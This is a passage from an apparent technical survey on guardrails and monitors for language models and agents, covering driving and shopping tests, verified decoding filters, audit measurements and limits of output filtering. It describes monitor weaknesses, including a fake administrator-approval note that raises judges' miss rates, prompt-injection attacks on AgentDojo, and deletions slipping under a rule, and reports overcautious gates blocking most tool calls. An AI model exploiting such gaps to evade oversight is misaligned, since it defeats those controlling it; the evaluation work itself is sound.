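This value assumes the best possible behaviour from now on, so it is not very informative for ordinary text. It suits a car better, because braking distances and obstacles limit what even the best driver can do, and because the fallback will actually take control.

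Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a 1-billion-parameter language model as the guardrail. In the driving test, the model read a description of the car's position and surroundings and chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The next table shows how well different models drove when in control the whole time.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
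|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the exact state of the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

When the guardrails only supervised other drivers, a monitor based on Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate. But its only response was to stop, which ended the simulation before the crash, whereas a real car would keep moving. The monitor did not increase the share of trips that reached the goal. ReGuard had the highest share with all three language models it supervised.

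Adding a good fallback to the Llama Guard monitor didn't help much either, even though one of the fallbacks had reached the goal in 81.9% of trips when it drove the whole way. The monitor had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and by then the car was often too close to the obstacle for any fallback to avoid it. ReGuard trained its monitor and fallback together, so the alarm came while the fallback could still avoid a crash.

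The monitor still flagged only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback could not recover. A recovery guarantee would require the monitor to flag all of them.

Another test used advice instead of direct control. A second language model played a human driver, and ReGuard wrote warnings when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with ReGuard intervening at 62% of the steps. With a driver who followed only urgent advice, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard intervened at 72% of the steps. ReGuard's prompt included the correct action, so the test measured whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe route.

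In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o without special training each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods, but the test shows why timing matters, because an agent that removes cheap items first can use up its five removals and leave the cart over budget, even though each removal lowered the total.

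ReGuard needs a simulator that reports failures, and each version is trained for one fixed safety rule. Driving and shopping within a budget meet these conditions fairly well, but conversation doesn't, because its harms may occur long after the text ends and depend on what the reader does.

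## Judging what the guarantee is worth

A developer may describe a shielded decoder as proved safe. The proof can be correct and still cover much less than a buyer expects. Ramnauth and colleagues complain that most work on guardrails never makes clear which behaviours it provably prevents, under what assumptions and for how long. A buyer can ask the developer, in this order:

1. What exactly did you prove? "No output breaks the rule", "every output finishes" and "the output stays close to the base model" are separate theorems.
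2. Which strings does the proof cover: every prefix or only finished texts, the answer alone or tool calls as well?
3. What does it assume about the model, the labels, the tokenizer, the output budget and the environment?
4. What does the decoder do when an assumption fails?
5. Does the proof cover the program that actually runs?

### A proof and its conditions

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) answers most of these questions with unusual precision. It proves a grammar filter correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If a prefix can still be extended to a grammatical text, the filter permits a token exactly when this remains possible after the token is added. It permits the end-of-sequence token exactly when the prefix is already a complete grammatical text.

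The theorem assumes that every character is also a token. It also needs a separator, such as a line break, that always ends the current word and has no other meaning. Python may fail this condition because its indentation carries meaning. The definition of a viable prefix doesn't include an output budget, so the theorem describes a perfect completion check, not a budget mask. The proof also takes the grammar's components as given, so the filter will enforce any mistakes a developer makes in writing the grammar.

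Work on the proof exposed a bug in the published design. Under a rule that allows "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, the design let a text end after "ab". Bhat and colleagues fixed the bug and verified the corrected version. They wrote their program for clarity rather than speed, and one of its searches can take exponential time. A developer who cites the theorem should therefore show that the faster program in the product makes the same decisions as the verified one.

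Other proofs have different conditions, but most of them fall under the same five headings.

| Assumption about | Example | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A learned filter runs on the model that produced its training data | Its forecasts may no longer fit |
| Labels | The judge recognises every violation | The shield passes whatever the judge misses |
| Tokenizer | Every character has its own token | Some acceptable texts become impossible to write |
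| Budget | The shortest ending fits at the start | The output may break off |
| Environment | Tools and users reply only in the expected ways | The guarantee lapses after an unexpected reply |

*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) lists the conditions for a company's database-query filter and pairs each guarantee with a test. One condition required the filter's pattern for column names to match every column name in the database. A test database had a column called "Official_ratings_(millions)", but the pattern excluded parentheses, so the model could start writing the name but never finish it. The filter produced an empty mask within 100 generations. GRID now checks this condition before decoding starts.

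The guarantee also depends on how the customer installs GRID. If GRID runs the whole decoder, it reserves enough tokens to finish the query and writes the ending itself when tokens run low. If it runs inside another program's decoder, it can only filter probabilities, so a query may break off at the token limit. GRID records this weaker mode in its log.

### What to measure

A proof usually covers only some of what a buyer cares about, and measurements have to cover the rest.

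| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Violations of the stated rule | Check every output, including unfinished ones, with a program that shares no code with the shield |
| Harm | Ask people, or a judge that played no part in building the shield, to rate outputs without seeing its scores |
| Empty masks and fallbacks | Count the steps with no permitted token and record what the decoder did next |
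| Needless interventions | Collect acceptable outputs from the base model and count how many the shield would have changed |
| Unfinished tasks | Divide the tasks left incomplete by all attempts, including refusals |
| Distance from the base model | Compare the probabilities of finished texts with and without the shield |
| Latency | Report the median and the slowest 1% of steps on a busy server |

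A shield can score perfectly against the judge that steers it, so a separate judge needs to measure harm. The tests of InferenceGuard and CARE both lacked one.

Most of these counts require a log of the shield's decisions. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that records every decision to block or allow, along with its rule, evidence and outcome. An auditor needs both kinds of record, because missed violations are among the decisions to allow.

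For a mask, the log also gives the distance from the base model. If Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, the divergence is the average, over shielded texts, of

$$\sum_t -\log Z_t$$

If every shielded text is acceptable, the divergence cannot be lower than −log h(∅), where h(∅) is the share of the base model's texts that are acceptable. An auditor can estimate the divergence and this minimum from samples. The difference between them is the avoidable distortion, which is 4.21 − 2.83 = 1.38 nats in the earlier example with tokens A and B.

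A filter that adds little latency to a single request can add far more under load. In GRID's first concurrency test, the filter increased the time per token by 1.26% for a single request but by 5,151% for 32 simultaneous requests. Later versions reduced the overhead for 32 requests to 1.51%, but a request for a database that GRID had never seen still slowed the other requests by about 34% for two-thirds of a second.

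For agents, an auditor has to take these measurements with the shield on, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray tested gates that approve or block tool calls on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with planted text. One gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. On 389 matched tasks, a more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only with the gate on, so logs from the unshielded agent would not have shown them.

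### Signs of a shield that checks only the next token

An auditor can find out how far ahead a shield checks by running the same prompts at several token limits, all long enough for an acceptable answer. With a local mask, nearly all finished outputs obey the rule, but many outputs never finish, and their number falls as the limit rises. Zhang's sentence graphs showed this pattern, and counting violations only among finished graphs would have shown none at any limit.

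Empty masks are another sign. In the log, Z stays close to one for most of the text and then suddenly drops to zero. With a completion check, unfinished outputs are the only sign left. With a budget mask, neither sign appears, and the weaknesses are in the content instead, as in the record with an attendee called "Dr.". All three kinds of mask can cause a lot of avoidable distortion.

These signs disappear from the log if the decoder switches to a looser rule, or to no rule, whenever the mask is empty. The count of fallbacks must therefore include any text the decoder emitted unfiltered. An empty mask can also come from a faulty condition, as with GRID's column name, so an auditor should check whether the rule itself still allowed an ending.

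### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose that a shield produces no violations in 3,000 independent tests. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. This bound comes from the rule of three, which approximates it as 3 divided by the number of tests. For a service that writes a million answers a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 violations a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

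Public test sets are smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate. On a set of 520 prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output.

The tests must also be independent. If an auditor runs 100 prompts 30 times each, the runs of any one prompt may succeed or fail together, as Zhang's retries did. In the extreme case where each prompt either always fails or never does, the 3,000 runs count as only 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3%. But running a prompt once isn't enough to show that it is safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models sometimes failed on a fixed prompt with fixed settings, and that three or fewer samples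 underestimated the risk.

Even with perfect independence, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the tests, so it doesn't cover attackers' prompts. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the violation rate when some users are hostile. If one use in 1,000 is hostile and half of the hostile attempts get past the shield, at least one use in 2,000 ends in a violation, however well the shield performs on ordinary traffic. Ray showed that adding a 16-token note falsely claiming an administrator's approval was enough to raise the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

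### One miss in 10,000 tokens

Small error rates per token add up over a long answer, just as small risks do. Suppose that one token in 500 would complete a violation and the shield's judge misses 5% of these. The shield then lets through one violation per 10,000 tokens on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a 1,000-token answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

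or about 9.5%. To bring this down to 1%, the shield could miss only about one violation per 100,000 tokens.

Misses in real text are probably not independent, since a judge that fails to recognise a topic will fail throughout the answer. If misses always came in groups of ten within one answer, the same average rate would affect only 1% of answers, but an attacker who finds the topic could get a harmful answer almost every time. Whatever the pattern, the union bound keeps the chance that an answer contains a miss at or below 10% if the average rate is right.

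### The rule and what people meant by it

A shield can have no bugs, no missed labels and no dead ends, and still allow harm that its specification doesn't describe. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports a small test of a monitor that approves an agent's actions. The researchers inserted 18 unsafe proposals into the agent's runs, including a series of six file deletions. The registered rule limited the number of deletions, so the monitor allowed the first five and blocked the sixth. It blocked 12 of the 13 proposals that the rules covered (92%), but only 12 of all 18 (67%). The 92% measures how well the monitor enforced its rules, but the 67% is closer to what the agent's owner would care about.

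Similar gaps appear when a developer turns a social norm into a number. In an example from Ramnauth and colleagues, "respond with empathy" becomes a requirement that the response's empathy score be at least 0.5 whenever the user's frustration score is high. A shield can enforce this requirement every time, but a response full of sympathetic phrases could pass without helping the user. In another of their examples, a user hints at suicidal thoughts and the model kindly suggests getting some rest. The reply is polite and mentions nothing forbidden, so a filter that checks only the current reply may pass it.

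Better data can reduce errors in a learned forecast of harm, and careful checking can catch a mistranslated manual, but neither fixes an omission in the specification itself. Testing against the specification can't reveal the omission, because the test omits the same thing. To find it, someone has to judge the results without relying on the specification.

A stricter rule isn't necessarily safer. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked output may have contained a warning or remedy the user needed, or evidence that the rule itself was faulty. They want developers to assess the harm a restriction may cause, and to name people with the time, information and authority to change the rule or suspend the system, rather than people who merely click "approve".

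### Harm that an outside filter cannot detect

Even a precise definition of harm may be too hard for a filter to apply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model has enough computing time to uncover the request hidden in such a prompt, but the filter doesn't.

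A similar result holds for filtering outputs. A language model can produce text whose harm becomes apparent only after more computation than any efficient filter can perform, even a filter with more computing time than the model. Someone who receives the text may still eventually do that computation.

Both proofs assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to open, and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

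Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety by themselves, and that auditors need access to the model's internals. They acknowledge that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorems concern the worst case and use a specially constructed kind of harm and specially constructed models, so they don't show how often an ordinary filter fails. The theorems also don't establish what a shield could detect if it read the model's hidden states.

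According to Amer and colleagues, if a model can write any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and no permitted ones exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The error rate in ordinary use may still be low, because the model may almost never write those texts. With a token limit, the number of possible outputs is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, but it may be impractical to build.

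Narrow, formal rules, such as banned phrases and grammars, avoid these problems. Rules about actions can also be easier to enforce than rules about the text that leads to them. No algorithm can determine for every program, from its code alone, whether it will ever delete a file. But a monitor that checks each command before it runs only has to block the delete command. This works as long as the monitor sees every action and the harmful ones are on its list. If the program instead writes a file with harmful contents, the monitor has to judge text again.
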